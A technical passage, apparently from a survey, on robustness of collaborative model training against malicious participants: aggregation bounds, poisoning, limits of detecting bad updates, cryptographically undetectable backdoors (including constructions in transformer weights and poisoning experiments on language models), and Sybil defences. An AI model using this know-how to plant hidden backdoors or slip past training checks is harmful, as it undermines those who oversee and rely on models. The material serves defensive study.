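The server measures how far each update lies from v, shortens any difference longer than τ to τ, and adds the average difference to v. With v = 1.0, τ = 0.3 and the original five updates, the −19 counts as 0.7 and the result is 0.94. No participant can move the result by more than τ/n, which is 0.06 here. The server compares each update only with v, so its computation grows in proportion to n, whereas Krum's grows with n². In peer-to-peer networks, each participant can clip around its own update. However, Raynal and Troncoso argue that any such distance-based rule lets attackers manipulate a participant about as much as honest peers can teach it.

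With both parts in place, the error shrinks towards zero as training continues. After T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient, which would be zero at the best parameters, is proportional to √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T). For 100 participants, a malicious share of 10% raises 1/n + δ from 0.01 to 0.11, so the same accuracy takes about eleven times as many rounds. Recruiting more honest participants would barely help if the malicious share δ stayed at 0.1, because 1/n + δ could not fall below 0.1.

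The proof for centred clipping has large constants, though. It covers malicious shares only up to 10%, and at that share it allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten this figure. The theorem shows that the error falls with time, but the evidence that it falls far enough comes from experiments. In their experiments, five of 25 participants attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier in several ways, including the method of Baruch and colleagues, and clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of an unattacked run.

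The proof also assumes that the same participants are malicious throughout. If the attacker could control different participants in each round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, but a system with open participation does not do this, so an attacker may be able to rejoin under a new identity with no history.

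### When honest participants disagree

Remembering past updates lets the server tell a persistent attacker from random noise, but an honest participant with unusual data also differs from the others in the same way every round. Suppose ten participants train one parameter, and at most two are malicious. Eight are honest and have data for which the best value is 0. The other two send the updates they would send if the best value for their data were 1. If they are honest and the loss is the squared error, the best value for the whole group is 0.2. If they are malicious, the best value for the honest participants is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it ends up with the same model, which must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them.

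Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, give the strongest general form of this limit so far. They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B, such that at any setting of the parameters

average of ‖∇fᵢ − ∇f‖² over honest participants ≤ G² + B²‖∇f‖²

where ∇fᵢ is the gradient on participant i's data and ∇f is the average of the honest gradients. G measures the disagreement that remains at the best parameters, where ∇f is zero. B measures disagreement that grows with the gradient, for example because some participants' gradients are much longer than others'. Up to a constant, the squared length of ∇f then settles no lower than

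κG² / (1 − κB²)

in the worst case. If honest participants agree at the best parameters, G is zero and so is this error. A larger κ raises it in two ways, by increasing the numerator and by bringing the denominator closer to zero. When κB² reaches 1, the guarantee disappears altogether.

Ruan and colleagues proved that training can do this well and that no better guarantee can be derived from κ, G and B alone. Their worst case uses an aggregation rule whose error is as large as κ permits, so a particular rule such as the median may do better. An earlier bound by Allouah and colleagues, which the paper cites, applies to every algorithm and puts the unavoidable error at about fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f). The denominator reaches zero when the malicious share is 1/(2 + B²), which is one half when B = 0 and one third when B = 1. The share of attackers that a system can tolerate therefore depends on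 its honest participants' data as well as on its aggregation rule.

Momentum does not remove this error. In one test, 17 honest participants held very different sets of handwritten digits and used large batches, so their gradients had little noise. Every robust rule did visibly worse than the plain average, and momentum made almost no difference. When participants had similar data but computed each gradient from a single image, the gradients were noisy, and with momentum the robust rules did nearly as well as the plain average.

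Bucketing is one way to reduce disagreement among updates. The server groups the updates at random, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the individual updates do. But one malicious member can corrupt its group's average. With 100 participants in pairs, 25 attackers could corrupt 25 of the 50 averages, so the limit on the fraction of attackers falls from one half to one quarter in the worst case, as *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out.

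A group of hospitals with a fixed list of members can use memory, but its G may be large. An open run can keep G small by giving everyone similar samples, but participants may not keep the same identities.

### Can poisoned data do as much harm?

The proofs so far allow an attacker to send any update. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under some conditions an attacker who can only tamper with training data can produce the same final model, even though no choice of data will produce certain gradients.

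They consider personalised federated learning, in which every participant has its own model and a penalty pulls these models towards a shared one. If an attacker can steer the shared model to some target by sending false gradients, then some set of poisoned data will bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and vice versa. The theorem has four main conditions:

- Each participant's loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck.
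- The learning rate stays constant.
- The attacker's false gradients settle down to a fixed value.
- A participant who supplies enough honest data ends up with a personal model arbitrarily close to the one that generated the data, whatever the others supply.

The proof uses the attacker's personal model as an intermediate step. Once the false gradients have settled, they pull constantly on the shared model, and some fixed personal model would pull on it in nearly the same way. The last condition ensures that the ordinary software will learn this personal model if given enough examples labelled by it. The attacker can then follow the protocol exactly, so recomputing the update from the data would not reveal the attack.

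Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. Deep neural networks generally do not, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so the data do not determine a unique set of parameters. The theorem can still apply if participants train only the last layer of a network and the attacker can construct inputs that produce the required values at that layer. It has little bearing on training all the layers of a language model.

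In an experiment on handwritten digits with a simple linear classifier, the attacker tried to make the shared model label every digit as the next one up. Ten honest participants held 6,000 images each. About 2,000 poisoned examples were effective against these 60,000 honest ones when the penalty was the squared distance between personal and shared models. Under that penalty, a participant's pull on the shared model grows without limit as the distance increases, much like its influence on an average. The corresponding gradient attack failed when the penalty was the plain distance, which caps each participant's pull.

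Because of the equivalence, impossibility results also apply to poisoned data. No algorithm in this setting can guarantee an error smaller than f/(n − f) times the largest disagreement between two honest participants. If a tenth of participants are malicious, this bound is one ninth of the disagreement. When participants' data is very heterogeneous, an operator can't rule out this harm by verifying that everyone ran the right software.

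More recent work has found that the two kinds of attacker differ in how they affect the model's performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies stability, which is how much the model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced. A less stable method has a weaker guarantee on unseen data. For convex losses and a near-optimal aggregation rule, poisoned data from f of the n participants worsen stability by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). Arbitrary updates worsen it by at least an amount proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)) when a third or more of the participants are malicious. With 49 attackers among 100 participants, these expressions are about 1 and 5.

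The gap arises because an attacker who sends arbitrary updates can react during training, whereas one who poisons data has to choose it before training starts. In the proof, the malicious participants watch the honest updates and switch to sending an enormous value if a single honest example has changed. When less than a third of participants are malicious, Boudou and colleagues have only an upper bound for arbitrary updates. It is therefore still unproved whether the gap persists at the small malicious shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for phones.

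## Proofs about telling malicious updates from honest ones

The theorems on aggregation rules bound how far malicious updates can move a model, whether or not anyone identifies them. If participants could recognise every malicious update, they could discard those updates and average the rest. Raynal and Troncoso claim that such participants would have nothing left to learn from each other. They base this claim on two theorems, one for each common kind of check. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some kinds of model, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even one that reads every parameter.

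### Two ways to score an update

An ideal check would compute the largest error the model could make on any input after applying the update. No participant can compute this, because there are too many possible inputs and each participant knows only some of them. Practical checks therefore compare a score R, which is easier to compute, with the threshold δ. Raynal and Troncoso sort these checks into two classes. Checks in both classes compare the update θ with a reference θ*, which represents what a good update should look like.

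A distance-based check computes

R(θ) = Δ(θ, θ*)

where Δ is a measure of distance, usually the ordinary Euclidean one. In a rule called RoFL, the reference is zero, so the score is simply the length of the update, and participants attach a cryptographic proof that the length is within the limit. In self-centred clipping, the peer-to-peer version of centred clipping, each participant uses its own update as the reference. Raynal and Troncoso also put MultiKrum in this class, although it fits the formula loosely, since each update has its own set of nearest neighbours.

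A behaviour-based check computes

R(θ) = π(θ; D) − π(θ*; D)

where π measures how a model behaves on the data D, for example its error rate. If the model makes 10% errors without an update and 12% with it, the update's score is two percentage points. One such rule, RD-SVM, rejects a received model if its loss is higher than that of the participant's current model. Another, ERR, rejects the updates that raise the error rate most.

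D is all the data the model should work on. A participant has only a sample of it, S, so it uses the score on S as an estimate of the score on D, which may be inaccurate.

### The two games

Cryptographers often define security through a game and ask how often a player can win it. Raynal and Troncoso define one game for recognising malicious updates and another for learning alone.

In the recognition game, R-IND, a challenger prepares one benign update and one malicious update and shows the participant one of them. The participant has its own data and possibly extra information, such as a server's view of everyone's updates. It wins if it identifies which kind of update it received, so random guessing wins half the time. The malicious update can come from any strategy, so the analysis isn't limited to known attacks.

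In the learning game, L-EUF, the participant trains a model using only its own data. The participant wins if the model's expected loss on D is within a small margin ε of the lowest loss any model could reach.

Learning potential is the gap between what a participant achieves alone and what it would achieve with everyone's data. If a hospital's own scans give a model with 80% accuracy and all the hospitals' scans together give 95%, the hospital's learning potential is 15 percentage points. A participant who can win the learning game with a very small ε has almost no learning potential.

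### No room for manipulation, no room for learning

Raynal and Troncoso prove (Theorem V.1) that if a distance-based check leaves a participant room to learn from others, some attacker can manipulate the training despite the check.

To keep every attacker out, a participant would have to choose Δ, θ* and δ so that all updates within distance δ of θ* are benign. According to Raynal and Troncoso, a participant who knows the task that well does not benefit from collaborating. It could, for instance, apply θ* itself, which has a distance of zero. A participant without this knowledge has to accept a region that contains some malicious updates. The check gives no reason to prefer one update in that region to another, so the participant can only guess which ones are malicious.

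The argument that a server able to recognise malicious updates could also learn alone is least convincing when the server's reference comes from the other participants. A server that uses the median of 100 updates as θ* has a good reference because most of the senders are honest, and it could not have produced that reference by itself.

The theorem also establishes only that some malicious update passes the check, and doesn't measure the harm. When nine honest participants sent 1.0 and the check allowed a deviation of 0.5, a malicious update of 0.5 passed and lowered the average by 5%. This counts as a failure of the check, even though training would have continued almost as before.

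### Is recognising really as hard as learning?

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, in which the defender judges a single input to a finished model. An attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and changes the function's answer on that input. The changed function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

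If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest confidence it can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of this kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. The same dimension determines how many examples someone needs to learn such a function. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, VC · ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one input in a thousand, the product is 1, and the defender may do no better than guessing. The defender's method is itself a form of learning. It repeatedly learns a fresh function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, lets the results vote on the input in question, and compares the vote with the suspect function's answer.

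So far this supports Raynal and Troncoso. But when the defender must work in polynomial time (the usual standard of practicality, meaning that running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), recognising can be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues' most natural example is the decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random and a backdoor affects very few of them, the trigger must lie at the end of an unusually long series of questions, which ordinary inputs rarely reach. The defender only has to count the questions and needs no examples or training. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size. None of this concerns updates, but the decision trees show that recognising an attack can take much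 less work than learning the task. Christiano and colleagues also constructed an artificial class of functions, built from random ones, that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. They had not found a natural class of this kind.

Partial detection also improves with the amount of evidence. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, considered a defender who has to decide whether a training set of N examples contains backdoored ones. Clean examples follow a distribution P₀, and an attacker replaces a fraction γ of them with examples from another distribution P_b. Even a defender who knows both distributions errs with a probability of at least

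½ − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With γ = 1% and a distance of 0.1, the error is at least 45% for 100 examples. For 500 examples the bound drops to 25%, and from 1,000 examples onwards it rules nothing out. This is the statistical reason for watching a participant over many rounds.

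A defender who doesn't know the attack is much worse off. If there are infinitely many possible examples, each detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. Detectors therefore have to assume something about the attack. Pichler and colleagues add that almost all the published defences they looked at had been tested only on backdoored models, so their false-positive rates are unknown.

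### How small changes add up

An attacker can reach a distant target in small steps, because changes below δ in each of τ rounds can add up to δ · τ. If the target is at a distance of 50 from the current model and combined malicious updates can move the model by δ per round, the attacker needs about 50/δ rounds, which is 100 rounds for δ = 0.5 and ten for δ = 5. If the organiser fixes the number of rounds in advance, the attacker can choose the most harmful target it can reach in that time.

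Lowering δ slows the attacker, but the same limit applies to honest participants. If a good model is also at a distance of 50 from the starting point, honest updates need at least as many rounds to reach it. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that no value of δ is good in itself. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) supports part of this with a proof that robust aggregation rules reduce accuracy and slow convergence even when nobody attacks.

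However, δ · τ is the most that an attacker could achieve if honest updates did not counteract the attack. Suppose ten participants train one parameter whose best value is 0, with a learning rate of 0.1. The nine honest participants send the parameter's current value as their update, which pulls it towards 0. The attacker always sends 0.5 less than they do. The average is then 0.05 below the honest updates, so the parameter drifts upwards until it reaches 0.05. At that value the honest updates balance the attacker's, and further training does not move the parameter. Dolatabadi and colleagues' bound, in which undetected harm is proportional to the threshold, relies on the same balance.

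Suppose the parameter has no effect on the honest participants' data, for example because it matters only when a backdoor's trigger appears. The honest participants all send 0, and the attacker sends −0.5. The parameter rises by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per round and reaches 5 after 1,000 rounds. The accumulation argument is therefore much stronger for backdoors than for attacks on ordinary accuracy, whose damage honest training tends to repair.

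### Experiments with distance-based checks

Raynal and Troncoso tested MultiKrum, RoFL and self-centred clipping on MNIST, with 18 honest participants and two malicious ones over 50 rounds. The attackers tried to drive all the parameters to zero by sending updates designed to cancel the honest ones. A model with all its parameters at zero gives the same answer to every input.

When participants had heterogeneous data, accuracy did not rise under any of the three rules, and with MultiKrum the honest participants' models finished close to the attackers' target. With similar data, accuracy rose, but the models still moved slowly towards the target. Raynal and Troncoso infer from this trend that the attack would eventually have succeeded. Fifty rounds are too few to establish this, because the honest and malicious updates might have balanced each other before the attack succeeded.

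They then varied the threshold in self-centred clipping:

| δ | Honest training without an attack | Training under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No rise in accuracy within 50 rounds | Models move very slowly towards the target |
| 1 | Accuracy rises but stays below its best | Attackers gain influence but not full control |
| 5 | Fast learning | Attackers gain almost full control within 50 rounds |

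Both columns speed up together, as the accumulation argument predicts. But the test covers only three settings of one rule on one task, so it can't show that every rule has the same problem. Centred clipping did much better when Karimireddy and colleagues combined it with momentum, even though the malicious share was twice as large.

The same attack produced the diabetes models that never predicted the disease. Raynal and Troncoso had distributed the patient records at random among ten participants, who held between 39 and 80 each, so heterogeneous data can't explain the failure. The 32% error rate also casts some doubt on the study whose set-up they copied. If that study's best model did no better than one that always answers "no diabetes", the overall error rate was a poor measure even without an attacker.

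In a third task, eleven cars, one of them malicious, trained a model to predict the steering angle from a photograph of the road. With MultiKrum and RoFL, the final model predicted an angle of 0° for every photograph. With self-centred clipping, it predicted only small turns in one direction. The typical error was about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study. Shorter training may explain some of the difference, since Raynal and Troncoso ran 300 rounds instead of 3,000. But a constant 0° is what a model with all its parameters at zero would predict. In the conference version of the paper, Raynal and Troncoso call such checks unsuitable for medicine and self-driving cars, where errors can injure people.

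### Checks that test behaviour

A behaviour-based check avoids one weakness of distance, since it measures what an update does to the model's answers. Its weakness is the data. In Theorem VI.1, Raynal and Troncoso state that a participant's advantage in the recognition game is proportional to its advantage in the learning game. Their proof sketch can be spelled out for a check that uses the loss:

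1. Suppose the participant's data S are ε-representative, meaning that every model's loss on S is within ε of its loss on D.
2. The score is a difference between two losses, so the score on S is within 2ε of the true score. The participant correctly judges every update whose true score is further than that from the threshold.
3. The participant can also learn alone by choosing the model with the lowest loss on S. That model's loss on D exceeds its loss on S by at most ε, and the best possible model's loss on S exceeds its loss on D by at most ε. The chosen model is therefore within 2ε of the best.
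4. Conversely, suppose another participant's data would improve the model a lot. Then S fails to represent some part of D, and the score on S is unreliable for that part.

For example, a hospital without any children's scans cannot tell whether an update ruins the model's ability to diagnose children, yet diagnosing children is what the hospital would most like to learn from a children's hospital.

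The sketch explains why participants with good judgement tend to have low learning potential, but it doesn't derive a constant of proportionality. It also doesn't rule out substantial partial detection, because judging a model takes less data than training one. A random sample of 1,000 test cases gives a fixed model's error rate to within about three percentage points, 95% of the time, however many parameters the model has. A large model trained on the same 1,000 cases might perform poorly. A participant could therefore have much to learn and still catch an update that raises the error rate by 20 points, provided the attacker had not tailored the update to those cases. It would miss slight harm and harm limited to kinds of input missing from its data.

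To test the theorem, Raynal and Troncoso trained digit classifiers with ten participants and varied how much one of them knew. In one series of experiments, this participant started with images of a single digit and gained the other digits one by one. In the other, its share of the images rose from 0.1% to 100%. As the participant knew more, it judged updates better and its learning potential fell. With a random tenth of the images, it accepted 31.5% of the malicious updates with RD-SVM and 36.9% with ERR. When it knew only two digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. A server that checked updates against a test set showed the same pattern.

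However, all ten participants in these tests were honest. Raynal and Troncoso labelled an update malicious if it worsened the model's score on the whole of MNIST by more than the threshold. Some of the errors may therefore concern updates that did very little harm, and the acceptance rates don't measure how much damage the accepted updates caused. Raynal and Troncoso expect a deliberate attacker to succeed more often, which is plausible for an attacker who exploits gaps in the participant's data but less so for one who wants to ruin the model outright. They also expect checks that combine distance with behaviour to face the same trade-off, though they did not analyse them.

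The conflict is sharpest when participants join to benefit from each other's data, as hospitals do. In a run like Covenant-72B, where people mainly contribute computing power, a validator can hold a representative sample of the training data and judge updates well. The group still needs everyone's machines to finish the training, and Raynal and Troncoso mention such efficiency gains as a remaining benefit of collaboration. Backdoors are harder for the validator to detect, because even a perfectly representative sample is unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger.

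### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a backdoor by examining the finished model can be impossible in practice, so the organiser cannot rely on this to catch backdoors that the checks during training miss. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

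They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. In the black-box version, the tester may only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also reads all the parameters. The paper has three main constructions:

| Construction | Models it covers | Undetectable to | Assumption |
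|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Black-box tests | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosines with random weights | White-box tests | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard in the worst case |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer of simple threshold-like units with random weights | White-box tests | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network is hard |

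A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. In the first construction, the company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Seeing some backdoored inputs does not help anyone produce new ones. The guarantee covers only black-box tests, because a person who reads the code might notice the signature check.

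The second construction hides the backdoor in random numbers. A random Fourier features model multiplies the input by many random vectors, takes the cosine of each result, and adds up the cosines with learned weights. The model's answer is the sign of the sum. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm and data, but draws the random vectors from a distribution that only someone with the key can tell from the normal one. Adding the key to any input reverses the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. This backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

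So proof of correct training on the right data isn't enough, because someone also has to guarantee the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which would work as long as at least one server is honest. A collaborative run could create its initial parameters the same way.

### What later work added

According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key to the lattice-based construction can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the backdoor. Having the key therefore gives no real advantage, although the backdoor remains undetectable.

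Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks that avoids this problem. For any input, the backdoor's owner can find a different input that gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Its first layer must compress n inputs into m values through random weights that stay frozen during training, and small changes must neither vanish nor explode between later layers. No test for the backdoor can then have an advantage much above √(m/n), even with unlimited computing power. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The owner's advantage in finding close pairs grows roughly as 2^(n/m), or 2¹⁰⁰ here.

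Ordinary image classifiers do not have frozen random layers, so *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a classifier that has already been trained normally. The attack changes a small part of the final layers and adds random noise to hide the change. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded on more than 93% of inputs with the trigger, and three existing detectors could barely tell models with the backdoor from models without it. Further training on clean data removed the backdoor only in some cases.

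Their proof compares the backdoored model with a version of the original that has the same kind of noise. They argue that a fair detector must accept this noisy version because it gives the same answers as the original. A defender who knew what the parameters should look like without noise might still be suspicious. The backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

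The results for language models are more limited. One construction applies to them but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical. Even the honest models in that construction must contain scrambled circuits. Another construction writes cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models, so that no efficient search finds an input that triggers the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this falls short of full white-box undetectability, because a tester might still notice that something is there.

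The attackers in all of these constructions control the finished parameters or the random numbers used to produce them, whereas a participant in collaborative training controls one update among many, and later rounds change the result. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that any neural network can be rewritten so that further training leaves it unchanged. But the rewritten network has an extra layer, which other participants would notice in a run with a fixed design. None of these theorems shows that a minority of participants could plant an undetectable backdoor through averaged updates, but they do show that inspecting the final model and finding no backdoor can't prove that nobody planted one.

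An attacker who only tampers with data has fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn it. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule, so poisoning cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

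Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to test this. The attack and the reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The defender needs examples of working triggers, which may be difficult to obtain, and reconstructing a rule from examples is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write to the parameters directly or use their knowledge of the secret to optimise the training inputs. Participants who can send arbitrary updates are therefore not covered, so verifying that they ran the right software would remove one route to a cryptographically protected backdoor.

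### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Undetectable backdoors may still be removable. The defense proposed in the 2022 paper adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, which cancels the effect of small changes to the input. This fails if the attacker's change is larger than the noise, and too much noise makes the model useless. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for one input can also defeat the defense by corrupting the answers for all nearby inputs.

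Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid the neighbourhood of the input altogether, using an idea from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and someone has corrupted its answer to 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, such as 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and for 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. The program then adds 77 and 65 and returns 42, the right answer, without ever being asked for 17 + 25. If the program is right on most questions, repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

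The method works because addition links the answer to one question with the answers to random others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their assumptions are about the task, so they hold whatever the attacker did to the model. The researchers regard these results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work for real-world models.

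## Open membership: fake identities, entry costs and spot checks

The guarantees for the median and for centred clipping hold only if the share of malicious participants stays below some limit. A hospital network can estimate that share because it knows its members, but the organisers of an open run can only count accounts. If one attacker joins 90 honest participants, the malicious share is about 1%. If the attacker registers ten times, the share rises to 10%, and with 90 registrations it reaches one half, where no aggregation rule can work. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume an honest majority in each pipeline stage, and fake accounts can break that assumption in the same way.

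### Why accounts are hard to tell apart

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argued that a large system without a central authority cannot realistically prevent fake identities. If computers know each other only through messages, two of them can directly prove that they are separate only by completing a task that one computer could not complete alone. A system might require them to reply quickly, store a large amount of unique data, or solve a puzzle.

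Douceur's puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that nobody can predict without computing it. The challenger picks a random number, and the newcomer must find data to put around it so that the hash ends in n binary zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes only one hash calculation.

Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

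- The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with 100 times that participant's resources can pass as 100 participants.
- If the system tests accounts at different times, one machine can pass for any number of accounts, one after another.
- If q existing accounts can vouch for a newcomer, then q malicious accounts can admit as many fake ones as they like.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a minimal attacker can gain several identities. With 90 honest participants and ten vouchers per newcomer, it can gain nine.

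Training removes part of the timing problem, because participants have to compute in every round anyway and each round can test them all at once. Participants still differ in resources, however. Covenant-72B expected at least eight high-end chips from each participant, so someone with 800 of them could supply the hardware for 100 participants. At best, a test of resources makes influence proportional to computing power, and the guarantees then hold only if honest participants own most of that power.

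### Recognising Sybils by their similarity

An attacker may need very few fake accounts to poison a model when participants hold different kinds of data. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit. The attacker's accounts held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one such account, the final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and with two, 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The attacker held only two of the twelve accounts, but these outnumbered the one honest participant who had images of 1s.

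Their defence, FoolsGold, needs no estimate of the malicious share. It relies on Sybils with a common goal sending updates that resemble each other more than honest updates do. The server works as follows:

1. It adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far, which cancels some of the noise from individual rounds.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of totals. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Parameters that strongly affect the model's output count for more.
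3. It finds each participant's highest similarity to anyone else. If a participant resembles an account that has an even closer match elsewhere, the server reduces the similarity between the two. This protects honest participants who happen to resemble a Sybil.
4. It gives each participant a weight of 1 minus the highest remaining similarity, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes very low weights to zero.

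Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98, and an honest participant has a similarity of 0.5 to one of them. The server reduces the 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.26. Before rescaling, the honest participant gets a weight of 0.74 and each Sybil gets 0.02. The last step reduces the Sybils' weights to zero.

FoolsGold blocked an attack by 990 Sybils on ten honest participants. It recognises larger groups of Sybils more easily, whereas most robust rules fail against them. Fung and colleagues gave MultiKrum the exact number of Sybils, but it still performed badly. The honest updates were far apart and the Sybils' updates close together, so MultiKrum discarded honest ones. In a later paper, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the same researchers found that the median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of Sybils grew. They showed that five Sybils among fifteen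 participants could prevent a model from meeting its stopping rule, so that training continued for as long as the attacker liked.

FoolsGold does worst against a single malicious account, which has no partner to resemble. The researchers suggest adding MultiKrum for this case. Sybils that know the defence can also disguise themselves by having one add random noise to its update and another subtract the same noise, which makes the updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged. Comparing only the most important tenth of the parameters, or fewer, defeated this trick on handwritten digits. A more patient attacker measures the similarity of its own accounts and sends harmful updates only when that similarity is low. With a very strict similarity limit of 0.01, this attacker would need at least ten Sybils for every honest participant who opposes it. Entry costs would make that many accounts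 expensive, but FoolsGold is meant for systems that may not have such costs.

Like centred clipping with momentum, FoolsGold needs participants to keep the same accounts. It also compares every pair of participants, which becomes slow as the group grows. Fifty participants form 1,225 pairs, but 1,000 form almost 500,000. Partly for this reason, *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) proposes a peer-to-peer successor called SybilWall.

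### Making influence costly

An organiser can instead make it harder to get an account, or to gain influence through one. The strictest method is an identity check by a trusted authority. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but somebody has to make sure that each person gets only one identity, usually by hand or in person, and cancel identities that are lost or stolen. A run with such checks is also no longer strictly open. Less demanding substitutes depend on other authorities. If a system allows one account per internet address, for example, its security depends on how easily people can obtain addresses.

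Under a stake requirement, participants put up something of value. If influence is proportional to stake, an attacker gains no extra influence by splitting a deposit among a hundred accounts, although a rich attacker can still buy a large share of it. The organiser can also confiscate the stake of anyone caught cheating, but this requires reliable evidence, because honest participants would lose their stakes to false alarms.

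An open system can require newcomers to do computational work. A puzzle at registration is a weak barrier, since one machine can solve puzzle after puzzle to register many identities. Probation spreads the work over time, and a newcomer's updates count only after a period of verified honest training. An attacker can complete probation honestly and cheat afterwards, but probation delays the attack, and the attacker must repeat the work to rejoin after a ban.

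### What a spot check catches

Bans require evidence, and checking every contribution would often cost as much as producing it. Suppose that validators check a random 5% of contributions and recognise every bad one they check. A party that cheats for r rounds escapes with probability 0.95ʳ:

| Bad contributions | Chance that none is caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 60 | 4.6% |

Spot checks are therefore effective against persistent cheating but poor at stopping a single bad contribution. If one bad contribution can plant a lasting backdoor, checking 5% of contributions still leaves the attacker a 95% chance of success.

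An attacker who can easily create accounts can make persistent cheating look like many isolated acts. If 60 accounts cheat once each, the validators catch three of them on average, and 57 bad contributions get through. A single account that tried to cheat in each of 60 rounds would get only about 18 through on average before being banned. An attacker who can freely replace banned accounts can continue indefinitely.

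If attackers forfeit a $1,000 stake when caught, each bad contribution costs them $50 on average. This deters only those who value a bad contribution at less than $50, so a saboteur with a strong motive might still pay.

Probation has a similar effect. An account that cheats every round lasts 20 rounds on average. If its replacement must work honestly for 180 rounds first, the attacker cheats only a tenth of the time. An attacker with 10% of the computing power would then have a malicious share of about 1% on average. But it could bring several accounts through probation and cheat with them all in the same round, so the organiser still has to limit the damage that one round can do.

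### Random validators, bans and probation

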